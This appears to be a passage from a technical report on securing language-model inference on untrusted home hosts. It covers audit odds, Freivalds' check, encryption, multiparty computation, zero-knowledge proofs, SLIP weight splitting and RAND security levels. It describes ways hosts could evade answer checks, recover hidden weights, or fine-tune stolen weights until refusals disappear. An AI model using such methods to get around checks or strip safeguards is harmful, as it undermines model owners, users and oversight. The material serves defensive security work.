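The system detects tampering faster when more layers have changed. Qwen3 8B has 36 layers, and each round checks four of them. If an attacker has changed four layers, the chance of missing all of them in one round is about 61%. Over ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens, it falls to 0.61^10, about 0.7%. If the attacker has changed only one layer, the chance of missing it in all ten rounds is (32/36)^10, about 31%.

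The system suits a vendor worried about dishonest resellers better than a network of home hosts. It assumes the attacker cannot tamper with the TEE and that the operating system is trustworthy. A host with full administrative control might report false information about which memory the model is using. The watermark identifies the weights, so it also would not reveal that someone had edited the prompt or the answer.

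### Checking a matrix product

Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, and there is a way to check a product without repeating it. Suppose a host claims that C = AB. In Freivalds' check, named after the computer scientist who published it in 1977, the verifier picks a random vector r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r:

A(Br) = Cr

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the host returns (19, 22) and (43, 51). The verifier picks r = (3, 5) and calculates:

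- Br = (5·3 + 6·5, 7·3 + 8·5) = (45, 61)
- A(Br) = (1·45 + 2·61, 3·45 + 4·61) = (167, 379)
- Cr = (19·3 + 22·5, 43·3 + 51·5) = (167, 384)

The second numbers differ, so the product is wrong. An unlucky choice of r, such as (1, 0), can miss the error. Both sides then equal (19, 43) because the zero removes the column with the mistake. If the verifier picks each entry of r at random from 0 and 1, a wrong product has at most a one-in-two chance of passing, by the argument in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Twenty independent checks reduce that chance to less than one in a million. Choosing the entries from a larger range of numbers gives the same confidence with fewer checks.

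Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while one check of the result takes about 50 million. But when a model generates one token at a time for a single user, the host multiplies a vector by a matrix, and *Maverick* (2026) points out that checking this result takes about as much work as computing it.

*Slalom* (2018) gets around this by using the fact that a model's weights stay the same. If the host claims that y = xW, the verifier can calculate Wr once, in advance, and then check each result with

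y · r = x · (Wr).

Each side now needs only one multiplication per number in the vector. The verifier must keep r secret, for example inside a TEE, because a host who knew it could design errors that pass the check.

The check cannot directly allow for rounding, so systems usually convert the numbers to integers and calculate exactly. It also covers only the multiplications, so the verifier has to do the model's other steps itself or check them separately. Zero-knowledge proofs can cover a whole calculation without revealing the weights, but they take far more computing.

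### How much checking is enough

A network can choose requests at random and check only those. Suppose a host cheats on 10% of requests and the network checks 1% of them perfectly. The chance that a given request is both false and checked is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the host escapes detection over 1,000 requests with probability

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

Over 5,000 requests, this falls to about 0.7%. The table adds hosts who cheat less often.

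| Share of requests altered | Chance of escaping over 1,000 requests | Chance of escaping over 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% |

Random audits work well against a host who cheats to save money, because small savings are hardly worth the risk of getting caught. A host who cheats on 10% of requests would still deliver about 100 false answers on average before first being caught. If the only penalty is exclusion, the host may be able to return under another name.

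A host who deliberately alters only a few answers is much harder to catch than one who alters many. Checking 1% of requests is as likely to catch a host who alters 10% of answers as checking every request is to catch one who alters 0.1%. Standard test prompts may never contain the words that trigger an alteration, so audits should use real requests. The host should also have to commit to each answer before learning whether it will be checked. Users can also ask for a separate check of an important answer.

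The calculation assumes that each check is perfect, which is optimistic for statistical tests. In one experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, a simulated fault picked randomly between the two most likely options for 1% of tokens. For the 30-billion-weight model, averaging the gaps didn't reveal the fault, but counting only the rarest, largest gaps revealed it from 10,000 tokens. A short altered answer would provide far fewer tokens to test.

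### What no audit can undo

A host who runs the model as promised can copy prompts or weights and still pass all of these checks, because copying does not change the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses similar checks to protect weights, but against an attacker who smuggles them out of a server by hiding them in ordinary answers. A host at home does not need to hide the data, because they can save it directly to a disk, and banning the node later would not erase the copies.

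## Encrypted computation and split weights with mathematical proofs

Unlike an audit, cryptography can hide data from the host during the calculation, and its methods come with mathematical proofs of what the host can learn. A proof is better evidence than a lack of known attacks, but it holds only under certain assumptions. Most of these methods are also far slower than ordinary inference. The table shows what each method offers when the calculation runs on a home host.

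| Method | Does the host learn the prompt? | Does the host learn the weights? | Is the answer proved correct? | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive masking | No | Yes | Only with an added check | A new random mask every time |
| Homomorphic encryption | No | Yes, unless they are encrypted too | No | Certain lattice problems are hard to solve |
| Secure multiparty computation | No | No, if the hosts hold only shares of them | Usually not | The hosts follow the rules and do not collude |
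| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Standard cryptography, such as secure hash functions |
| SLIP, a way to split weights | Yes | Only part of them | Yes, with SLIP-SEC's added check | The exposed part is useless alone, and masks are new every time |

### Hiding a number with a mask

Suppose a user wants a host to multiply 5 by a weight of 2 without learning the 5. They calculate modulo 17, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 16, like hours on a clock.

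1. The user picks a random mask from 0 to 16, for example 15, and sends 5 + 15 = 20, which wraps around to 3.
2. The host computes 2 × 3 = 6 and returns it.
3. The user works out the mask's share of the result, 2 × 15 = 30, which wraps around to 13.
4. The user subtracts it. 6 − 13 = −7, which wraps around to 10, the correct answer.

The host knows the weight but learns nothing about the input. Every possible input has exactly one mask that turns it into 3, and all the masks are equally likely, so even unlimited computing power would not help. This protection requires a new mask for each input. If the user hid an 8 with the same mask, the host would receive 6 and could tell that the two inputs differed by 3.

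The third step has the same drawback as masking in partial shielding. With a whole matrix, the user would have to do the multiplication that the host was supposed to take over. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes a further difficulty when the weights are also secret. The correction depends on both the user's mask and the owner's weights, and neither the user nor the owner wants to reveal their part.

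*Maverick* solves the first problem for models with public weights. It builds each mask by adding up a few randomly chosen columns of a large public matrix. Anyone can multiply that matrix by the model's weights once, in advance, and the user gets the correction for each mask by adding up the matching columns of the product. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, this reduced the user's work from 135 milliseconds to 7, including a check of the host's answer. The masks are not perfectly random, so the proof relies on an extra assumption that nobody can efficiently tell them from random ones. This assumption is called dual learning parity with noise.

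In this private mode, every multiplication needs a round trip between the user and the host, because the user does the steps in between. The researchers therefore tested it on GPUs connected by a very fast link inside a server. With a model of 72 billion weights, the trusted GPU took 19–27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time spent preparing masks. MOSAIC (Chiang, Zingg and colleagues, 2026) took 43 milliseconds. It also hides the weights from the untrusted GPUs, but it doesn't check their results and it adds a little noise to the answers.

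*Maverick* has a second mode that checks the answer but lets the host read the prompt, and it needs only one round trip. A laptop without a separate GPU received 7–15 verified tokens a second from a version of Llama 4 with 400 billion weights, which the laptop could not have run itself. The connection carried 1 gigabit a second with a 10-millisecond round trip, and few homes can upload that fast.

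### Computing on encrypted prompts

With homomorphic encryption, the host calculates on encrypted numbers and only the user can decrypt the result. A toy version for single bits uses a secret odd number, such as 101. To encrypt a bit, the user adds a random even number and a random multiple of 101:

- 1 + 6 + 7·101 = 714
- 1 + 4 + 5·101 = 510

To decrypt, the user divides by 101 and looks at the remainder, which is odd for 1 and even for 0. The remainders are 7 and 5, so both numbers stand for 1. If the host multiplies the two encrypted numbers, it gets 364,140. The remainder is then 35, which is odd, so the result decrypts to 1, the correct answer for 1 × 1.

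The small even numbers are noise, and multiplication makes the noise grow. If the host multiplies by 510 again, the remainder should be 35 × 5 = 175, but this is more than 101, so it wraps around to 74. Because 74 is even, the user gets 0 instead of 1. Real systems use much larger numbers and different schemes, but too many multiplications still make the result wrong. A language model needs so many multiplications in a row that the host has to keep reducing the noise with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

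Real encrypted computation schemes generally rely on versions of Learning with Errors, the problem that ArrowCloak's designers wrongly thought protected their weights. These schemes don't verify that the host ran the right model, since a host can compute something else on the encrypted data.

Most research encrypts only the prompt. That works when the model's owner runs it, but a home host running a secret model would see the weights. The owner could encrypt the weights too, but multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. The prompt and weights would also have to be encrypted under compatible keys. If only the user held the decryption key, the user could decrypt any weights the host passed on, and if only the owner held it, the owner could read the prompt. They would need to split the key between them so that neither could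 decrypt alone.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on an encrypted 128-token prompt, using one H100 GPU. They report a speed 4.51 times that of an earlier system, THOR, which took 1,651.9 seconds, so one pass through the model takes about six minutes and produces one token.

In most such systems, the user has to decrypt each result, choose the next token and encrypt it again. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system in which the server chooses tokens under encryption, so the user can send a prompt and disconnect. On an H100, GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds to generate each new token. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than 16 hours. These times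 already include optimisations that made each token almost nine times faster, partly by caching earlier results, which reduced bootstraps per token from 11,751 to 1,072.

Encrypted data also takes up far more space. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), which covers models up to Llama 3 8B, an encrypted block that can hold 32,768 numbers can take up about 29 megabytes. Unencrypted, the same numbers would take up 64 kilobytes at 16 bits each.

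*TurboFHE* (2026) automatically divides encrypted inference among several GPUs, including consumer cards. A home server with 16 GPUs could use such a system, but even with a perfect 16-fold speed-up, Fan and colleagues' six-minute pass would still take 23 seconds.

### Sharing a calculation among hosts

Secure multiparty computation lets several hosts compute on data together without any of them seeing it. Each number is split into random-looking shares that add up to it. A user working modulo 17 can split 5 into 12 and 10, since 12 + 10 = 22, which wraps around to 5. If both hosts know that the weight is 2, each doubles its own share. They get 7 and 3, which add up to 10, which is 2 × 5.

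Secret weights make this harder, because the hosts then have to multiply two numbers that neither of them knows. A common solution uses random numbers a and b and their product c, which someone prepares in advance and splits into shares. To multiply an input x by a weight w, the hosts reveal only d = x − a and e = w − b, and use the formula

xw = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

With x = 5, w = 2, a = 3, b = 4 and c = 12, the hosts reveal d = x − a = 2 and e = w − b = −2. The formula gives 12 + 8 − 6 − 4 = 10. The hosts can't learn anything about x or w from these differences because a and b are random. Each host can calculate its share of the result alone, but only after the hosts exchange messages to reveal d and e.

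A language model needs a huge number of such exchanges. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead of multiparty computation to communication. The paper on PUMA, an earlier system that *FESC* (2026) cites, claims "secure inference of LLaMA-7B in five minutes" in its title. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, *SecMoE* (2026) reduced communication by a factor of 1.8 to 29.8 compared with two earlier systems. In that design, the user is one of the parties and the server holds the weights, so a home host acting as the server would hold the weights.

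*FuseFSS* (2026) instead uses two servers, each with an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation card, which is related to the card in SPAN's home nodes. Its estimates for servers in different places assume a connection of 400 megabytes a second with a 4-millisecond delay. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second would take 160 times as long to send the same data.

The proof for *FuseFSS* also assumes that both servers follow the rules, and two-server designs fail if the servers pool their shares. On a home network, nobody can easily verify that two hosts are independent. If one person controls 30% of the nodes and the coordinator picks two at random, that person has a 0.3², or 9%, chance of getting both shares. It would be safer to put one share in a data centre and the other in a home, but the data centre would then have to do a lot of the work.

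### Proving that an answer is correct

A zero-knowledge proof lets a host show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights to the user. The model owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, and the host then proves that those weights and the user's prompt produce the answer. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes this as a way for providers to prove, without revealing their parameters, that they have not substituted a smaller model.

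This method hides the weights from the user, but the host still needs to read both the weights and the prompt to make the proof. On a home node, it therefore prevents false answers but not theft.

Many systems rely on the sum-check protocol, which verifies a long sum without adding every term. Suppose a host claims that the sum of g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1 over the four combinations of x and y, each 0 or 1, is 11 modulo 17.

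1. The host adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, which gives 7x + 2. The user checks that x = 0 and x = 1 give 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The user picks a random x, such as 5. The formula gives 37, which wraps around to 3. The host now has to show that g(5, y) adds up to 3, and sends 15y + 11. The values for y = 0 and y = 1 are 11 and 26, which also add up to 37.
3. The user picks a random y, such as 4, and compares the host's formula with the original. Both give 71, which wraps around to 3.

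A host with a false total would have to send a wrong formula at some point. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so checking the formula at a random number will probably expose the lie, and almost certainly will if the modulus is much larger than 17. The method saves work because a sum of a million terms needs only about 20 rounds. The matrix multiplications in a language model are sums of this kind.

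The time needed to produce such proofs has fallen quickly. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured another system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a model of the same size, with a 183-kilobyte proof that took 2.4 seconds to verify. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) proved whole answers from two small models, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Verification took 1 to 3.7 seconds. They reached 1,855 tokens a minute by dividing the work among several machines.

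The largest model with such a proof is the 400-billion-weight Llama 4. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which detects both cheaper substitutes and attackers who alter the text on its way to the user. According to *Maverick*, FlashProve took 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one new token after a 1,024-token prompt, and verification took about 21 seconds. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports 110 tokens a second on the same kind of GPU. The proving time in *Maverick* works out to only about 17 tokens a second even if the whole prompt is counted, so the higher speed probably comes from proving many more tokens together.

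Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the proofs add an overhead of 70 to 95 times the computation of ordinary inference. That is too much for every request, but a network could require proofs for a random 1% of requests, which would not quite double its total computation. Unlike the statistical checks in TOPLOC and DiFR, these proofs need no allowance for rounding differences.

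Other work suggests that proving times could fall further. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves that a company trained a model as claimed, includes a proof of one pass over 512 tokens. The proving time rose only from 16 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion weights to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so that many machines can work at once, and links the layers with hashes so that a host can't replace the data passed between them. But if home hosts shared this work, each would need the weights of the layer it was proving.

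*Towards Verifiable AI* describes an alternative that needs less computation but reveals a few weights with every proof. The host commits to all the activations, then reveals those along one path through the network and the weights that connect them. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4, with a proof of about 3.4 megabytes. This is a spot check, because the user sees only one path.

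### Keeping the most important part of each matrix

None of these methods yet lets a single home host run a secret model at a useful speed without learning its weights. *SLIP*, from researchers at Microsoft, is an attempt to do this. It gives the host most of each weight matrix and keeps a small but essential part on a trusted machine, such as a data-centre server. This is a form of partial shielding, but with a proof about what the host can learn from the messages between the two machines.

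To split a matrix, SLIP uses singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple components and ranks them by strength. For example, the matrix with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has two components:

| | First row | Second row | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger component | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | Trusted machine |
| Weaker component | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | Host |
| Sum | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | Nobody during a request |

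For a language model, the trusted machine might keep ten components of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Multiplying by these components takes about 82,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the whole matrix.

The model then works as follows, where a is a layer's input:

1. In advance, the trusted machine picks a random mask r and calculates rW(host), where W(host) is the exposed matrix.
2. When a request arrives, it sends a + r to the host, using numbers that wrap around as in the example with 17.
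3. The host multiplies this by W(host) and returns the result.
4. The trusted machine checks the result with Freivalds' check, then subtracts rW(host) to remove the mask.
5. It adds aW(secret), its own part of the product, and applies the layer's non-linear function.

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems about this protocol. The first covers a host who follows the rules but records everything. Apart from the prompt and the final answer, every message to that host consists of uniformly random numbers, which the host could have generated alone. These messages therefore reveal nothing about the secret components, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

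The second theorem covers a host who returns false results. The chance that the trusted machine accepts a wrong answer is at most

L / |F|^k,

where L is the number of layers, |F| is the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, and k is the number of random checks per layer. With 32 layers, arithmetic modulo a number near 2^31 and one check per layer, this is about one in 67 million. A second check reduces it to less than one in 10^17.

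The theorems cover a simple network without the steps that mix information between tokens. Jain and colleagues say the protocol also works for other layers that combine a matrix multiplication with a non-linear function, and *SLIP* describes a version for language models.

### What the theorems take for granted

Jain and colleagues assume that the exposed weights give an attacker no advantage over someone who can only query the model. *SLIP* hypothesizes that every large language model can be split this way, and supports the hypothesis with experiments.

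In tests on Llama 2 7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small, removing fewer than ten components from one type of matrix in a single layer could ruin the model. Its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from around 10 to thousands. The researchers also tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2 by fine-tuning it on a public dataset. This attack failed when the host held 92–97.5% of the model, but repair became easier when the host held more.

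Other attacks could be stronger. If the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the host could fill the gap with the public model's strongest components, which are probably similar to the missing ones. The schemes for scrambling weights failed because of the same weakness.

The exposed matrix also reveals information about the secret part. In the example above, multiplying (1, 1) by the host's part gives (0, 0), because the trusted machine removed everything in that direction. The host can therefore tell that the secret part is some multiple of a matrix of ones, and one known input to the layer and its output would reveal the multiple. *SLIP* states that an attacker can recover the secret part with a few queries if the trusted machine keeps only one component, so it requires at least two.

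Keeping more components on the trusted machine helps less than it appears to. If the machine keeps ten components of a square matrix, it stores about 82,000 numbers, but by the same algebra only 10 × 10 = 100 numbers remain unknown to the host. Rounding the exposed weights would make the clue they provide less precise, and the host would still have to infer the 100 numbers from the model's answers, because the masks hide the intermediate results. But the fine-tuning test used a general method that does not use this shortcut, so a skilled attacker would probably do better than the test suggests.

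The masks also protect a layer only if its neighbours are split too. To save time, *SLIP* gives less important layers entirely to the host, which then needs their inputs in readable form. If a single split layer sat between two such layers, the host could see its input and output, and with enough of these pairs could often solve for its weights. The owner should therefore split consecutive layers.

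The SLIP protocol does not hide prompts from the host, which receives both the input and the final answer. *SLIP* leaves the protection of prompts to future work.

### SLIP over a home connection

The researchers simulated the delay on a simplified Llama 2, with a third of its layers split between an edge device and a cloud server, but did not measure a working system. In the simulation, the device's calculations took 150 milliseconds, the data transfer took 71 and the cloud's calculations took less than 1. The cloud did only 1.5% of the operations.

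A home connection could be much slower. For example, suppose 11 of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers are split, the home uploads at 20 megabits a second, and a round trip to the trusted machine takes 20 milliseconds. Each split layer needs at least four exchanges per token, one after another, so the round trips alone take about 0.9 seconds. The host must also upload about 1.9 megabytes per token, at four bytes per number, which adds another 0.75 seconds. Together, these delays limit the node to roughly one token every 1.6 seconds, not counting computation time.

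Long prompts would be worse. The node can process all the tokens of a prompt together, which avoids most of the round trips, but it still has to upload the results for each token. For a 1,000-token prompt, it would have to upload about 1.9 gigabytes, which would take about 12 minutes.

The 1.5% figure also leaves out the preparation of masks, which *SLIP* describes as computationally demanding. Every token needs new masks, and calculating rW(host) takes as much work as the multiplication that the trusted machine hands over. For the split layers, the design therefore shifts the work earlier but doesn't reduce it. The trusted machine can prepare masks in large batches when it is idle, which GPUs do efficiently, and it avoids the work for layers that it gives away whole. Mixing new masks from a small prepared set would take less computation, but that shortcut let Saini and colleagues recover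 scrambled weights.

### What a proof leaves out

A theorem describes a protocol, but a programmer still has to implement it correctly. If a bug made the random number generator repeat its output, the masks would repeat too and would no longer be secret. Jain and colleagues list weak randomness, side channels and network attacks as threats that real deployments must handle separately. A trusted machine might create a side channel, for example, by taking slightly longer to process some secret values than others. The theorem in *FuseFSS* explicitly allows the servers to learn the sizes of the data.

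Proofs can also be wrong. *Maverick* shows that one version of an earlier masking scheme, called Slalom at the Carnival, can leak information about the user's input despite its claim of privacy. The paper also reports that researchers broke the main encodings in VERITAS, a system for checking calculations on encrypted data.

A proof of correct inference does not verify the quality of the model. If someone tampers with the weights before the owner commits to them, every altered answer will come with a valid proof. Users also need a trustworthy way to learn which commitment belongs to which model, since a dishonest coordinator could give them the commitment for a cheaper model.

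A customer can still train a copy of the model on its answers. *SLIP* excludes this kind of theft from its guarantee and notes that no rigorous defence against it exists.

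## What security assessments say about where valuable weights may run

A proof of what a host learns from a protocol cannot show whether a particular model is safe in a particular building, so model owners rely on security experts to judge that. The experts assume a certain kind of attacker and assess which defences would stop one. Much of the published work builds on a set of security levels from the research organisation RAND.

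### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined each level by the attackers it should stop:

- SL1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets
- SL3: criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees
- SL4: most operations by the leading state-sponsored groups
- SL5: the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority

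The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, security companies, AI developers and elsewhere. With the experts' help, they rated 38 ways to steal weights on a five-point scale, based on how likely each type of hypothetical attacker would be to succeed. The scores are rough averages of opinion, not observed rates of theft, which would be hard to measure because capable attackers often go unnoticed for years.

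The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about physical break-ins and side channels, which matter most for a machine in someone's home. They also disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The assumptions may also soon be outdated. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources.

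### Which requirements a home machine could meet

RAND lists the measures a system would need at each level. The table applies some of them to an unattended machine in a private home.

| Requirement | Level | Could a home machine meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a management system | SL2 | Yes, if the model owner runs the key service |
| Keep weights on servers and never on local devices such as laptops | SL2 | Perhaps for a dedicated server, but not for someone's own computer |
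| Guard the site, admit only authorised people and log visitors | SL2 | No |
| Keep weights in a few centrally managed places | SL3 | No, if every node has a full copy |
| Search often for intruders, for example every hour | SL3 | No |
| Use hardware to limit how fast data can leave | SL4 | Yes for the internet connection, but not for someone who opens the case |
| Use a TEE that resists physical attack | SL4 | Not with the server TEEs that researchers have broken |
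| Ban phones and other devices nearby | SL4 | No |
| Isolate the weights completely, or seal them in a special module at an SL4 site | SL5 | No |

A home machine therefore does not meet SL2, which is meant to stop only opportunistic attackers. A malicious host is more like the insiders considered at SL3, because the host has legitimate access to the machine's location.

Limits on outgoing data also help less in a home. In RAND's example, a server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. At that rate, copying an 8-billion-weight model compressed to 4 bits per weight (about 4 gigabytes) would take little more than a year. RAND acknowledges that such limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

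The special module in the last row would work like a hardware security module, a sealed device that uses secret keys without releasing them. It would hold the weights, run the model and release only the answers. This seems the most plausible way to put a secret model in a home, but RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and would still have kept one at a guarded site. In 2026, experts still considered it something to develop. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank work on AI security by importance. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security services to AI developers.

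### Buildings designed to keep out states

Later work has built on RAND's levels. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a draft standard for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard puts AI development on a network with no outside connections. Computers that can read the weights go in a more isolated area, which must be inside a single facility. Its rooms have radio shielding, interlocking doors and, where safety rules allow, no windows. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

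This is nearly the opposite of a fleet of home servers, though the draft covers training and internal use, not services for the public. According to MATS, a research training programme, the group is building mock versions of such data centres with AI developers and aims to show how to reach this level by 2028.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers running finished models and also assumes attacks by the most advanced state attackers. Its design divides the system into strictly separated parts and limits what can move between those parts with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers use mathematical methods to verify the most important components and protocols.

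Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe similar choices for an AI data centre. They chose fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and as few people on site as possible, and accepted delays and downtime as a result. An empty building therefore helps security if the site can keep everyone else out, which a side yard can't do.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make its design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says that proven technologies are enough to build it today. In 2024, RAND had said that SL5 was not yet possible. The newer design avoids part of the problem by giving up features that most commercial services need. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototyping, so its claim that the design can be built today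 is not based on tests of a finished centre.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to knowledge of how to build models, proposing five more levels. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories. A stolen node could also reveal some of it, because a thief may be able to work out a model's design from the structure of its weights.

### What AI developers have committed to

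In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections called the ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says these aim to make dangerous misuse harder and to prevent theft of the weights. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, which summarizes an earlier version of the underlying policy, says the security measures target non-state attackers. RAND's SL3 covers roughly the same range of attackers, and a home machine does not meet it.

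Anthropic has since reorganised the policy. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect in July, and Anthropic calls it a voluntary framework. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own roadmap and moves the notes on the ASL levels to an appendix. A roadmap is easier to revise than a fixed requirement, so it gives outsiders a weaker guarantee.

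OpenAI's older post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposes six measures, including trusted computing for AI chips, isolation between customers and better physical security for data centres. OpenAI says these will take research and investment, so they are goals more than a description of existing servers. A home node with the right hardware could provide the first two to some extent, but not the physical security of a data centre. Anthropic describes confidential computing as only one component of its effort to protect weights.

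Practice may be looser than these documents suggest. RAND's SL2 prohibits keeping weights on researchers' laptops, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that AI developers sometimes still do so.

### Why an owner cannot undo a theft

Once someone has copied a model's weights, the company can't cancel them as it could a stolen password. RAND counts one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing news reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

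Running a stolen model is much cheaper than training one. RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, while generating 1,000 tokens cost less than half a cent. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens from a stolen copy. Besides the weights, the thief would need suitable hardware and the model's design.

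Theft removes the owner's safeguards too. Filters and account bans work only while people use the owner's service. Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves some protection in the weights, but a thief can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. The owner cannot send the stolen copy a safety update. Newer models may reduce the copy's commercial value, but its dangerous capabilities remain.

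### The case for spreading inference out

None of this applies to a model whose weights are already public. RAND excludes such models from its recommendations because securing particular copies no longer has any value. If a public model is good enough for a task, running it in a building designed to stop spies would add cost without protecting the weights. Supporters of home networks can therefore accept everything RAND says about secret models and still see a large role for idle Macs and home servers.

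Spreading a model across many home machines helps keep a service running, but is less useful for keeping the model secret. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes an "unprecedented concentration of value" in the data centres that train the most advanced models, and expects them to attract states and sophisticated insiders. A fire, power cut or raid can disable one large site, while a network of homes loses only a few nodes. However, the risk of a leak grows with every copy of a secret model, and a network with a single coordinator still has a central weakness.

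Sealed nodes might protect users' privacy better than ordinary cloud servers. Without confidential computing, a cloud server's administrators may be able to read every prompt. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a serious risk, and staff can be careless, take bribes or face threats. A sealed node that proves to the user what software it runs could shut out both the operator's staff and a host who has only a password. A host who broke into one node could read only the small share of the network's conversations that it handled, whereas a central provider may have access to all of them.

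NVIDIA makes a related case for businesses. It says most inference today requires a compromise, because AI developers want to keep their weights on their own servers while customers want to keep their data on theirs. It argues that confidential computing on the customer's premises lets the developer keep control of the weights while the customer decides what data goes in and where the answers go.

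This shows that a sealed node can be better than an unsealed server in a data centre. But the same seal works in a guarded building, where an attacker has less chance to attach an interposer. NVIDIA's example also involves a business the developer knows and can hold to a contract, which is easier than policing thousands of households. For prompts, the advantage depends on encrypting them all the way from the user to the node, which Darkbloom does not do.

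### Four kinds of work

The protections a task needs depend on whether the model and the data are secret. In the table, "public data" means that neither the prompt nor the answer needs to stay private.

| Model and data | Example | Main protections | Suitable for a stranger's home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, public data | Translating a public website | Checks for altered answers | Yes |
| Public model, private data | Summarising medical notes | Encryption from user to node, a TEE the user can verify, clearing memory, and answer checks | Only if the user accepts the risk of a physical attack |
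| Secret model, public data | Translating the same website with a company's secret model | Guarded hardware, a TEE, control of the keys, limits on queries, and answer checks | Only if the owner can afford to lose the weights |
| Secret model, private data | Summarising medical notes with a secret model | All of the above, with separate controls for the owner and the user | No, if a leak of either would be serious |

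If the model and the data are both public, the host has nothing secret to steal, so only the answers need checking. But the data must also reveal nothing private about the person sending it. A question about a published court case may use only public facts and still reveal that the person asking is involved in the case.

The safest home machine for private data is the user's own, if it is free of malware and powerful enough to run a public model. A stranger's node makes more sense for work that would embarrass someone if it leaked than for work that could ruin them.

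Protecting a secret model has no equally simple solution, even if all the data is public. The model needs a guarded site as well as a trusted execution environment, unless its owner can tolerate its theft, as Google apparently can with Gemini Nano.

When the data is private too, the user needs to verify that the software hides prompts from the owner, and the owner needs assurance that the user cannot extract the weights. Confidential computing in a guarded building can offer both if the user can check the attestation independently.
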